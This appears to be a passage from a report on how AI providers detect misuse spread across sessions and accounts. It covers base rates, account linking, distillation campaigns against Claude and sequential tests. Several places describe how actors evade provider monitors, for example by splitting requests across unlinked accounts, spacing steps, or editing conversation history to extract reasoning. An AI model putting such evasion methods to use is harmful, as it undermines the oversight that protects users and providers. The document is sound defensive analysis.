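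The most basic difference is that alert correlation starts from alerts, and a well-made fragment may never trigger one. A provider that stores only its monitors' flags would have nothing to correlate in the phishing case. It would need to store weaker signals, such as low scores or the subject of each session, for a large share of its traffic. It would also need to keep them far longer than the 20 minutes after which the 2004 system dropped a pattern. Each extra day of sessions compared adds more unrelated ones that match by chance.

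### Do event logs come too late?

Azarafrooz thinks this approach is wrong for AI agents. SIEMs were designed for attacks that defenders could observe only through their effects, such as a failed login or a changed file. An attacker using an agent first has to tell it what to do. An instruction to summarise a settings file and send the summary to an outside address is a plan for theft in plain English, and it exists before the agent acts. A SIEM finds the matching log entry only after the theft.

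The argument has a mathematical form. It treats an attack as a chain in which each stage depends only on the one before:

goal → prompt → action → log

The attacker's goal shapes the prompt, the prompt leads the agent to act, and the action leaves a trace in the log. Each stage can lose something. A request may fail because a file doesn't exist, because the agent lacks permission or because the model refuses. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, and a theorem called the data processing inequality states that it can never grow along such a chain:

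information(goal; prompt) ≥ information(goal; action) ≥ information(goal; log)

Azarafrooz concludes that no amount of cleverness applied to the log can recover what the earlier stages lost, so detectors should work on prompts.

The theorem applies only when the goal affects the log solely through the prompt, and real attackers also do things outside the prompt. If they keep their plans in saved files, as the Chinese-speaking group did, a prompt that just tells the agent to continue reveals almost nothing about the goal, while a log of the machines the agent then contacts reveals a good deal. The phisher also left evidence of the goal outside any prompt by buying a web address one letter away from the company's own.

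A conversation that contains at least as much information as the log may also still contain almost none. A fake login page that goes online under a misspelt company name is easy to recognise, even if the phisher's request was identical to a developer's. The chain would wrongly imply that nothing after the request could help. The inequality also concerns what an ideal detector could extract, whereas a real one may do better with ten tidy log fields than with a long, rambling conversation.

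Stated intent can also be false. A monitor that reads only prompts cannot check a claim of permission like those in the Cisco Talos logs, but one that also sees which systems the agent contacted could compare them with the systems the customer is known to own.

The contrast between prompts and logs is weaker than it looks, because a provider can log the prompts. Azarafrooz calls the SIEM an analogy rather than the system under test, and grants that companies often send every prompt and tool call to a SIEM. The remaining argument, about timing, is strong where a single session can do the damage, since an agent may copy a file seconds after reading the request. But correlation doesn't have to wait for a nightly search, and an early version of the 2004 system ran in real time.

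When a campaign is spread over weeks, a log entry that comes too late to stop the second session can still help stop the third. Finding the pattern at all is harder. When Azarafrooz gave a language model the complete log of prompts at once, the model lost about half its recall on attacks designed to be visible only across sessions.

Finally, a defender needs to know which attacks succeeded as well as what the attacker's goal was. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the prompts might have shown every target, but the organisations that were breached have to change their passwords first.

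## False alarms and what worked in security operations

Correlating alerts gives analysts fewer to read, but most of those may still be false. Intrusions are so rare compared with ordinary activity that even an accurate detector usually raises more false alarms than true ones. Axelsson worked this out for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The same arithmetic applies to an AI provider looking for a few harmful accounts among millions.

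### The base-rate problem

Axelsson starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease. If a million people take the test, it flags 99 of the 100 who are sick and about 10,000 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they forget how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

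To get the general formula, let p be the base rate (the share of accounts that are harmful), R the recall and F the false positive rate. Among N accounts, the monitor raises N × p × R right alarms and N × (1 − p) × F wrong ones. Precision is the right alarms divided by all alarms, and N cancels out:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful accounts and about 10,000 of the harmless ones, so its precision is 90 / 10,090, or about 0.9%. For half of the alarms to be right, the monitor could flag only 90 harmless accounts, which would require a false positive rate of about 0.0009%, or one harmless account in 111,000.

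| False positive rate | Right alarms | Wrong alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Better recall hardly improves precision. If the monitor caught all 100 harmful accounts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, its precision would still be only 1%. Axelsson found the same for a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each of which affects about ten records. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, 66% of alarms are correct if the detector catches every intrusion record, and 58% if it catches 70% of them. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% are correct even at perfect recall.

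Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring a detector well before that point. Nobody had tested this on security staff, so he relied on research in power stations and factories, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

A monitor with 0.9% precision can still be useful. It narrows 10 million accounts down to about 10,000, and one in 112 of those is harmful instead of one in 100,000. If each review took ten minutes, one person could review them all in about 42 working weeks. A large company could afford that, but it could not ban all 10,000 accounts automatically, because about 99% of them are harmless. The false positive rate a provider can tolerate therefore depends on how it responds to an alarm.

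Reviewers may also do worse when real cases are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises earlier experiments in which people got worse at spotting malicious emails as such emails became rarer. In another experiment, one group trained on alarms that were 52% real and another on alarms that were 12% real. When both groups then judged a set with 32% real alarms, the first group caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms.

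### When several signs help

A second sign of misuse can greatly improve precision, which is easiest to see using odds. Before any alarm, the odds that an account is harmful are 1 to 99,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by R/F, which is 900 in the example, to about 1 to 111.

Suppose that half of harmful accounts show a further sign, such as a payment card that a banned account has used, and only 1% of harmless accounts do. If this sign is independent of the alarm, it multiplies the odds that a flagged account is harmful by another 50. Of the flagged accounts, 45 harmful and 100 harmless ones have it, so precision rises to 31%. Another independent sign with the same rates would leave about 22 harmful accounts and one harmless one, for a precision of about 96%. But a provider that requires the alarm and both signs misses more than three-quarters of the harmful accounts. A running score misses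 fewer, because a strong sign can make up for a missing one.

The multiplication works only if a harmless account that shows one sign is no more likely than other harmless accounts to show the next. Companies that run phishing drills for their clients don't meet this condition. They ask for imitation login pages and for emails in a client's name, and they may host the pages at lookalike addresses. Each of these signs is rare among customers in general, but these companies can show all three for legitimate reasons. If 1,000 of the 10,000 wrongly flagged accounts belonged to such companies and showed all three signs, precision would be about 2% instead of 96%.

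Two classifiers trained on the same examples also tend to make the same mistakes, so their results may not be independent. Independence is hard to check. If the three signs are independent, only about one harmless account in 10 million should show all of them, and a provider would have to examine a very large number of accounts to notice that the real figure is a hundred times higher.

### What analysts say about false alarms

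For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, the teams that review an organisation's alerts. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. One survey respondent said that one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

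Many of these "false positives" were what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the rule correctly matches the activity it looks for, but the activity has a legitimate reason. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The rule also catches real attacks, so the analysts couldn't turn it off and had to know what the customer sold.

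The analysts most respected alarms from correlation rules they had written for a particular organisation using several data sources, and least respected alarms that came without an explanation. Alahmadi and colleagues recommend that alarms be reliable and explainable, support the analyst's own reasoning, include context about the organisation, and adapt to different networks. They did not test whether such alarms lead to better decisions. Most of the centres were in the UK and in the security industry, and analysts may overrate rules they wrote.

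*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) reports that detection rules create more needless work when they detect a stand-in for an attack instead of the attack itself, repeat the same alert without limit, or treat failed and successful attacks alike. Broad rules also create more work, although their breadth is meant to catch more attacks. One security operations centre applied the paper's design principles and reduced its workload without losing coverage.

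Analysts can also be right without being able to explain why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from that centre. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but seldom gave a correct justification. This would be a problem for an AI provider that has to tell a customer why it closed their account.

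### Counting alerts at one centre

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), measured what analysts had only estimated. They studied about 116 million alerts that one network monitor raised between 2018 and 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois with a security team of nine. They also had reports on the successful attacks there, 11 of which fell in those years. For the last 19 months of the data, they sorted the alerts by cause:

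| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempts | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7.1 million | 49% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 24% |

The 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks. One set off 1,101 of them, while another, in which an insider used the centre's computers to mine cryptocurrency, set off a single alert. The share of alerts that come from real attacks therefore depends heavily on how many alerts each attack sets off.

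The benign alerts included 2.7 million caused by outside companies testing the centre's defences with its permission, and 2.6 million caused by failures in its own logging. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up but not documented.

Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the alerts, which still left almost 14,000 a day. By contrast, *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at about 100 alerts a day and the largest at nearly 1,000, but notes that no standard benchmark exists. Part of the gap is probably because some organisations count every alert and others count only those that reach an analyst.

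The monitor also missed four of the 11 attacks, which account owners or other sources reported. The alerts mostly came from what attackers did after getting in, such as scanning other machines. An attacker who quietly took some passwords or meeting notes left little for a network monitor to find.

In one case, an attacker got into a database server at 3:42 a.m. The first alert came two minutes later, and an analyst cut the server off at 7:11. Yang and colleagues then searched older records and found that the same attacker had scanned the centre on five days about a month earlier. Those scans had set off five alerts, but nobody had acted on them.

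The five alerts were weak evidence at the time, even if they now look like a missed chance for correlation. The centre had blocked some 720,000 attacking addresses, about a quarter of which had been active on more than one day. The three later attacks did stand out, because each set off a rare combination of alerts on one machine. This is encouraging, but there were only three attacks, and the researchers chose to present the measures that separated them best.

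### Tests of risk scoring

Companies that use risk scoring report large improvements. One said that the share of its alerts that were real rose from 7% to 33%, and another said that its alerts fell by a factor of 800. They reported these figures in talks at conferences held by Splunk, which sells risk-scoring software.

*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports the first systematic test of risk-based alerting. The researchers ranked the alerts in eight datasets by several measures and calculated how often a real alert ranked above a false one (the AUC). Combining all the measures gave an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. In one dataset, 44 of 9,186 alerts were real. The top tenth of the combined ranking contained 43 of them, while the top tenth by severity contained about 29.

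The best single measure was the number of different rules a machine sets off within an hour (AUC 0.87). It works better than counting alerts because a misconfigured program may repeat one alert thousands of times, while an attack with several steps tends to set off several kinds of alert.

These results are less encouraging for slow misuse. The 0.92 figure relies on alerts from both before and after the one under review. With earlier alerts only, the average fell to 0.75, barely better than severity alone. A security team can wait half an hour for the later alerts, but an AI provider using a two-month window would have to wait a month for the same benefit. Uetz and colleagues tested no window longer than a day, and they note that attackers could space out their steps to escape the scoring. Only one of the eight datasets came from a real company, and even there the researchers staged the attack.

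Test sets can also make a detector look much more precise than it would be in practice. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigates security alerts. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real cases and rejected 73.4% of the false ones. Since 475 of the 794 cases were real, about 84% of the cases it judged real were real. If only one alert in 100 were real, as one analyst in the Oxford survey by Alahmadi and colleagues reported, that share would be below 4%.

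### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers break-ins that the company investigated in 2025. Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had got jobs as IT workers.

The victim's own staff noticed first in 52% of cases, outsiders told the victim in 34%, and the attackers did so in the other 14%. Attackers who want a ransom have to make themselves known, and in ransomware cases they were first to tell the victim 44% of the time. A short median time to discovery therefore doesn't necessarily mean good detection. A trade article on Fixed Intel gives a median of 146 days for 2015, and some of the improvement since then may come from criminals who announce themselves.

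Some intruders stay in a network for longer than its logs are kept. Break-ins with the BRICKSTORM backdoor lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that such organisations can't find out how the intruder got in or how much of the network was affected. Other intruders act very quickly. Criminals who break in and pass their access to a second group now do so within a median of 22 seconds, compared with more than eight hours in 2022, so analysts have no time to correlate anything between the break-in and the handover.

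The figures also leave out intruders nobody has found. Mandiant recommends that security teams correlate events instead of reviewing alerts one by one. The advice is plausible, but the report doesn't compare organisations that do this with those that don't, and Mandiant's owner, Google, sells security software.

### Target and SolarWinds

In 2013, attackers stole customers' card details from the US retailer Target. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target had recently installed a $1.6 million detection system from the security company FireEye. The system detected the malware and raised a high-risk alarm. Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off.

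*CORTEX* (2025) cites the Target breach as an example of the danger of overwhelming analysts with noise. Noise may be why people ignored the alarm, but this is an inference. Correlating the alarm with other evidence, such as activity on the same machines, might have given them more reason to act, but the alarm was already correct and urgent and had reached the right people. The case is better evidence that detection is useless without a response than that Target needed better correlation.

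The SolarWinds breach came to light in December 2020 through a much weaker sign. Someone had registered a second phone to confirm logins on a FireEye employee's account. FireEye's security staff asked the employee about the phone and learned that it was someone else's. Their investigation led to SolarWinds, which makes network-management software. Intruders had hidden a backdoor in the software's updates, and up to 18,000 customers had installed it since the spring.

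The first clue was one odd event, which somebody checked by asking a question. Investigators needed correlation afterwards to connect the phone to other activity and trace it back to the software. Correlation might also have found the intruders earlier, since the other victims may have had useful evidence in their logs that nobody put together.

Not every new phone deserves an investigation. People often replace their phones, and we hear about this one because the check found something. The check was worthwhile because it took little effort and gave a clear answer, so asking 1,000 employees about their new phones is reasonable if it uncovers one spy.

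### What an AI provider can use

The furniture shop example suggests that a provider should work on learning what its customers do, as well as on improving its classifiers. If it has verified that a customer runs phishing drills, it can expect that customer to request imitation login pages, but it should still watch the account because someone may steal it. The risk-scoring tests suggest giving more weight to different kinds of warning than to many repeats of the same one, at least within a day.

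A provider can also refuse service at once more easily than most security teams can. A security team that disconnects a server may stop its own organisation's work, so it is cautious about automatic responses. An AI provider can refuse one request, or pass an account to a slower and more careful monitor, without much harm to an honest customer. It can therefore use a first monitor with many false alarms, as long as those alarms lead only to mild measures. Providers can also take a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies one for computer networks, in which the defender sets how long to wait before responding.

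But the provider rarely learns whether harm followed. If it clears the phisher's accounts by mistake, the victims may never know that the attacker used an AI model, so nobody corrects the provider. It may then record the accounts as harmless and train its next monitor on that error. Appeals from banned customers reveal some of the false alarms, but not the attackers the provider missed.

Staged campaigns can fill part of this gap. If a provider's own testers spread a harmful project over several accounts, the provider knows which accounts are involved and can measure how many the monitor catches, though real actors may behave differently. With real accounts, the provider often can't check by asking, as FireEye did with its employee, because the only person it can ask is the account holder, who may be the one it suspects.

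## Deciding which accounts belong to the same actor

A provider that finds a warning sign on one account usually wants to know what else the same actor has been doing. The phisher from the first section used three accounts, and none of their separate scores reached the alarm threshold. To combine the scores, the provider has to link the accounts. It can seldom be sure that two accounts belong to the same actor, so it has to estimate how likely that is.

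A linking key is anything two accounts share that helps show whether the same actor holds them, such as a payment card or a pattern of working hours. A match multiplies the odds that one actor holds both accounts, using the same calculation as for an alarm. The multiplier is the chance of a match if one actor holds both accounts, divided by the chance if different people hold them.

Suppose the provider has caught one of the phisher's accounts, and the other two are somewhere among 10 million. The odds that any particular account is one of the two are about 1 to 5 million. If half of all pairs of accounts held by one actor share a payment card, and only one in 10 million pairs with different holders do, finding the caught account's card on another account multiplies the odds by 5 million and makes them even. A shared network address is weaker evidence. If half of the pairs with one holder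 share an address, and one in 10,000 pairs with different holders do, a match raises the odds to only 1 to 1,000.

If both match, multiplying gives odds of 5,000 to 1 in favour of a single actor. But many people who share a card are relatives, and relatives usually share a home network too. The address therefore adds almost nothing once the card has matched, and the provider is back at roughly even odds. (All of these figures are invented.)

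### What ties accounts together

The best linking keys are ones that strangers rarely share and that an actor can't cheaply replace. These ratings are rough judgements:

| Linking key | Cost of changing it | Innocent people who share it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | High | Hardly anyone, except victims of identity theft |
| Payment card | Medium | Families, employees of one firm |
| Device | Medium | Families, library users |
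| Network address | Low | Offices, universities, customers of one mobile network |
| Timing | Low for one person, higher for an automated operation | Colleagues, people in the same time zone |
| Writing style | Low to medium | People who copy prompts or use the same software |

A match is also weaker when many accounts share that particular card or address. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reports how many people logged in to Facebook from each network address on one day. Most addresses had fewer than 100 users, but a few had more than 100,000. Two accounts are probably related if they share an address with three users, but probably not if the address has 100,000. The paper also found that malicious accounts used too many different email providers for the provider to be a reliable sign.

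### Fifty trillion pairs

The odds above apply when the provider starts from a known account. If it instead looks for any two accounts that belong to the same actor, it has to compare every pair. N accounts form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 million accounts form about 50 trillion. A coincidence that affects one pair in a billion will produce about 50,000 wrong links.

If 1,000 actors hold three accounts each, there are 3,000 true pairs. Even if the provider found all of them by comparing every pair of accounts, only about 6% of its links would be right. If it starts from one known account, it makes 10 million comparisons and should expect 0.01 wrong links. If it starts from 1,000 known accounts, it should expect about ten. Investigators therefore have good reason to work outwards from one suspicious request or account, as they did in most of the published cases that explain how the investigation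 began.

Wrong links can also form chains. If account A matches B and B matches C, a provider may treat all three as one group even though A and C have nothing in common. If the 50,000 wrong links fall at random, they create about 500 chains of three, each the same size as the phisher's set of accounts. The provider could require all three pairs to match, which would almost never happen with random links. But it would then miss the phisher if the first two accounts share only a card and the last two share only a device. The rule would also still produce some wrong groups, because real coincidences aren't random. A family of three that shares one card, for example, matches on every pair.

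### Accounts that act in step

Cao and colleagues built a system called SynchroTrap that finds groups of accounts without starting from a known one. It looks for accounts that repeatedly do the same thing at about the same time:

1. SynchroTrap records who did something, when, and one further detail, such as the network address it came from or the page it concerned.
2. It counts two actions by different accounts as a match if that detail is identical and the actions fall within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
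3. It computes how similar each pair of accounts is over a longer period, such as a week.
4. It links the pairs whose similarity passes a threshold, and treats all accounts that a chain of links connects as one group.
5. It discards the small groups. Facebook's security team set the minimum at 200 accounts, because almost everyone in groups above that size turned out to be malicious.

The measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, which divides what two sets have in common by everything they contain:

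similarity = matches / (actions by A + actions by B − matches)

If account A uploads ten photos from an IP address, account B uploads eight from the same address, and six of A's uploads match six of B's, the similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5. SynchroTrap compares only accounts that share an IP address or a target, which avoids most of the trillions of comparisons needed to check every pair.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts in total. Security staff inspected random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts were malicious. Facebook's other methods had missed about 1.9 million of the accounts. Nobody had a full list of malicious accounts, so we don't know what share SynchroTrap missed.

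Cao and colleagues suspect that the accounts act together for financial reasons. Attackers rent machines by the hour, and their customers order a certain number of likes or followers by a deadline, so running all the accounts in batches from a few machines is cheapest.

The phisher has no such customers. The sessions about the page could take place on Monday and those about the email on Thursday, so no two actions would fall within the same hour. The sessions also have no obvious common target. A thousand fake followers of one Instagram account all point to the same account number, but the phisher's requests concern a login page, an email and hosting. A provider could compare the meaning of the requests, but would need other methods to do so. The minimum of 200 accounts would also exclude the phisher's three accounts, the Bangladeshi propagandist's 29 and the Iranian spyware developer's 16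 one-person organisations.

The researchers also prove a limit on how many accounts can act on one target without any two becoming too similar. But for their example of one-hour windows over one week, the limit is about 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to have any practical effect.

### Networks that copy models

Companies that copy AI models behave much more like the sellers of fake followers. In distillation, developers train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. They often do this legitimately with their own models, but a competitor can also do it in secret. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

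| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

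Anthropic claims both that the accounts belonged together and that a particular company was behind them. Shared payment methods support the first claim but do little to support the second, for which Anthropic relies more on metadata and network addresses. It has "high confidence" in its attributions and says that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Outsiders can't check this without the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

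*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a further accusation in June, against operators linked to Alibaba. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of the same practice in September. The agencies' advisory gives the general accusation more weight, although the agencies may have drawn on evidence from AI companies.

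Bulk copying produces conspicuous traffic. The 24,000 accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, and Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. The phisher needs only five sessions, which would not visibly increase anyone's traffic.

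Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested how much of a stretch of traffic must come from someone copying the model for the copying to be detected. They measured how far the mix of topics and wording in windows of 1,500 requests differed from that of normal traffic. Their detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless windows. It caught every window in which at least a quarter of the requests came from someone copying the model, 93.7% of those with a tenth, and 59% of those with a twentieth, or 75 requests. Even if all five of the phisher's sessions fell into one window with one request each, they would make up only 0.3% of it. The detector also flags a whole window without identifying the accounts responsible.

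The false alarm rate was higher on other data. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) ran the same kind of test on successive weeks of real chats and got 11.6% false alarms with a threshold that should have allowed 1%. A likely reason is that Liu and colleagues drew their reference traffic and their harmless test windows from the same pool, whereas real traffic changes from week to week. Ordinary users can also look coordinated by accident, such as when a homework deadline sends hundreds of students to a chatbot with the same problems.

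Khilar's own detector, which looks for groups of accounts that share an unusual focus, caught the simplest copying campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. But copying accounts made up at least 14% of all accounts in those tests. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught the campaigns and kept false alarms under control. Anthropic's 24,000 accounts would be only 0.24% of the accounts at a provider with 10 million. An earlier version of the detector also flagged harmless groups testing a model on a standard set of maths problems from several accounts, about as often as it flagged copiers.

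### From a few known accounts to the rest

When that earlier version raised a correct alarm, almost all the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but they made up only 12% to 31% of it. Khilar then started from 30% of a campaign's accounts and searched for others that shared their focus, which recovered 96% to 100% of the full set. This is a best case, because Khilar gave the search the size of the campaign and set its threshold using the same weeks it was tested on.

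Timing can also link accounts when the content of their requests does not. An operation with hundreds of accounts needs software to decide which account sends the next request, and this software leaves a pattern in when the accounts are active. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, gives the example of eight workers (copies of a program) that share forty accounts. Each worker waits for an answer before it sends another request, so no more than eight accounts are busy at once, and when one goes quiet, another soon starts. SynchroTrap may miss these accounts because it looks for accounts that act together, not ones that take turns.

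Khilar measures this with a ratio:

R = variance of the number of busy accounts / sum of the variances of the individual accounts

Two accounts that are each busy half the time each have a variance of 0.25, so their variances sum to 0.5. If their activity is independent, the variance of the total is also 0.5 and R is 1. If they take turns perfectly, exactly one is always busy, so the total never varies and R is 0. If they are always busy at the same moments, the total is always either 0 or 2, so its variance is 1 and R is 2.

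When a fifth of a group's accounts were already known, ranking the other accounts by timing placed the remaining members above unrelated accounts with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 for several kinds of software. This required at most 20 minutes of traffic, including in tests among as many as 3,069 real accounts. A search of the same real traffic without any known accounts failed to find the rotating groups that Khilar had planted there, as we would expect given the number of account pairs to compare.

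Timing can show that accounts share software but not what the software is for, because a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same pattern as a copier. Timing also wouldn't help with the phisher, who opens a few sessions by hand.

### Correct links that mislead

At a university, thousands of students may share a few network addresses, and a deadline can make their timing and questions match too. A provider that knows an address belongs to a university can give it very little weight when linking accounts, but this also makes it harder to link the accounts of an actor who studies there.

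A shared payment card shows that two accounts are connected, but the account holders may be a parent and a teenager. If the provider bans every account the card has paid for, it punishes one of them for what the other did. It would do better to treat the card as a reason to review the other accounts and then judge each on its own sessions.

Resellers make it unclear who the actor is. One network in Anthropic's February disclosure ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with requests from unrelated customers. In its September threat report, Anthropic adds that some AI labs passed their own users' requests to Claude without telling those users, so the person typing may not know which model is answering. The provider needs to link all of a network's accounts to shut it down, but it also needs to separate the customers within each account to work out whether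 any of them is planning something harmful.

Because accounts can be stolen, a correct link may lead to a victim rather than the attacker. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, used one company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Among the reviewed accounts that SynchroTrap caught installing malicious apps on Facebook, 64% had been hijacked through malware or by tricking the owner, and 29% were fake.

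Facebook therefore cancelled only the actions of a detected account that matched those of the other accounts in the group, and it made the account pass a test, such as a CAPTCHA, to continue. An AI provider could similarly block the sessions that fit the campaign and ask the owner to replace the stolen key. Even so, between 5% and 15% of the accounts that SynchroTrap detected turned up again, some of them because the attacker or the owner had passed the test.

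### A banned user who returned

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). An automated system had flagged the account, but the staff who reviewed it saw no sign of credible and imminent planning.

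She also had a second account. CP24 (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. The company's systems for keeping out banned users had missed the account, and it discovered the account only after the police published her name.

It is unclear whether linking the accounts would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had not called the police over the conversations on the first account, so linking the two would have helped only if it had led OpenAI to close the second account in time or to find the combined history more alarming. OpenAI says that under its revised rules, the first account alone would be enough for it to contact the police. The threshold for calling the police may therefore have mattered more than the failure to link the accounts.

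Looking up one named person is much easier than recognising every banned user who signs up again. Suppose a provider has banned a million accounts and gains 100,000 new ones a day. Checking every new account against every banned one takes 100 billion comparisons a day. If each comparison had a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, the provider would wrongly identify about 100 new customers a day as banned users. If it checked new accounts only against the 1,000 most dangerous people it has banned, it should expect one such mistake every ten days. OpenAI promised to get better at detecting people who return, and to give priority to the "highest-risk offenders". This seems sensible, since a person can then review every match.

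### Checking who people are

A provider could avoid some of this guesswork by asking users to prove who they are. Anthropic argues in its September report that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Research on toxins, for example, may lead to a painkiller or a poison, and Anthropic's classifiers can't reliably detect which the user intends. The company wants evidence about the account and the institution behind it, and enough stored data to notice misuse.

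Knowing who someone is doesn't establish what they intend. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher who worked on bird flu at a credible institution exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher was in a country where Anthropic offers no service, and used a server in the United States and an automatically generated username. An identity check would probably have revealed the location, but it would not have shown whether the research was safe to support, since it could help people recognise a pandemic virus or create one.

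Anthropic said in February that it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these special-access routes most often.

These checks also burden honest people. A programme that requires institutional affiliation excludes independent researchers and hobbyists. One that requires an identity document excludes people without an accepted one and deters those with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents. These burdens are easier to justify for a few dangerous uses than for ordinary conversations.

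One argument for requiring verified identities is that account histories are more useful when accounts are hard to replace. If a new account is free, the phisher can open one for each of the five sessions and lose nothing when the provider bans it. With verification, the phisher will probably have to put several sessions on one account, where a monitor can read them together. Verifying honest users also helps because the provider can then be stricter with unverified users and, as Sun and colleagues found, block far fewer honest requests.

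But stricter checks also make other people's accounts more valuable to steal or rent. The networks that resell Claude already use false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys. On Facebook, some attackers used Gmail addresses even though these cost more on the underground market. A higher price probably reduces the number of fake accounts and pushes some actors towards stolen ones, which have a history of legitimate use. The provider can still watch for a sudden change in how an account is used.

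A milder option is to limit what new accounts can do. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier parts of a conversation with some of Anthropic's newest models. Copiers had used such edits to extract the models' private reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company's new methods together cut the data that copiers collect by around 90% to 99%, so the effect of this one limit is unclear. Honest new users lose a feature and some developers have to change their software, but nobody has to prove their identity.

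## Adding up weak evidence over weeks and months

An actor who stays on one account, or whose accounts the provider has linked, leaves a history in which no single request is strong evidence of misuse. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to add up such evidence as it arrives. Manufacturers first used his method to stop testing a batch of goods as soon as the result was clear.

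### Wald's sequential test

The test compares two hypotheses, such as that an account is harmful and that it is honest. Each observation has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability if the account is harmful divided by its probability if the account is honest. (The multipliers for alarms and linking keys were also likelihood ratios.) The monitor multiplies these ratios together as observations arrive. It raises an alarm if the product reaches an upper threshold, clears the account if the product falls to a lower threshold, and otherwise waits for the next observation.

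Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds that an account is harmful start at 1 to 100,000, and that a harmful project is twice as likely as an honest one to produce each fragment. Each fragment then doubles the odds. Ten fragments bring them to about 1 to 98, and 17 make them slightly better than even, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. Three more would make them about 10 to 1.

Many campaigns need fewer than 17 fragments. The phisher's five sessions, for example, would raise the odds only to 1 to 3,125. For five sessions to reach even odds, each would have to be ten times as likely to appear in a harmful project as in a harmless one. If an actor spreads 17 fragments evenly over five accounts that the provider hasn't linked, no account holds more than four, so the odds for any one account reach at most 1 to 6,250.

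Wald also gave simple formulas for the thresholds. If α is the highest false positive rate we will accept and β is the lowest recall, then:

upper threshold = β / α

lower threshold = (1 − β) / (1 − α)

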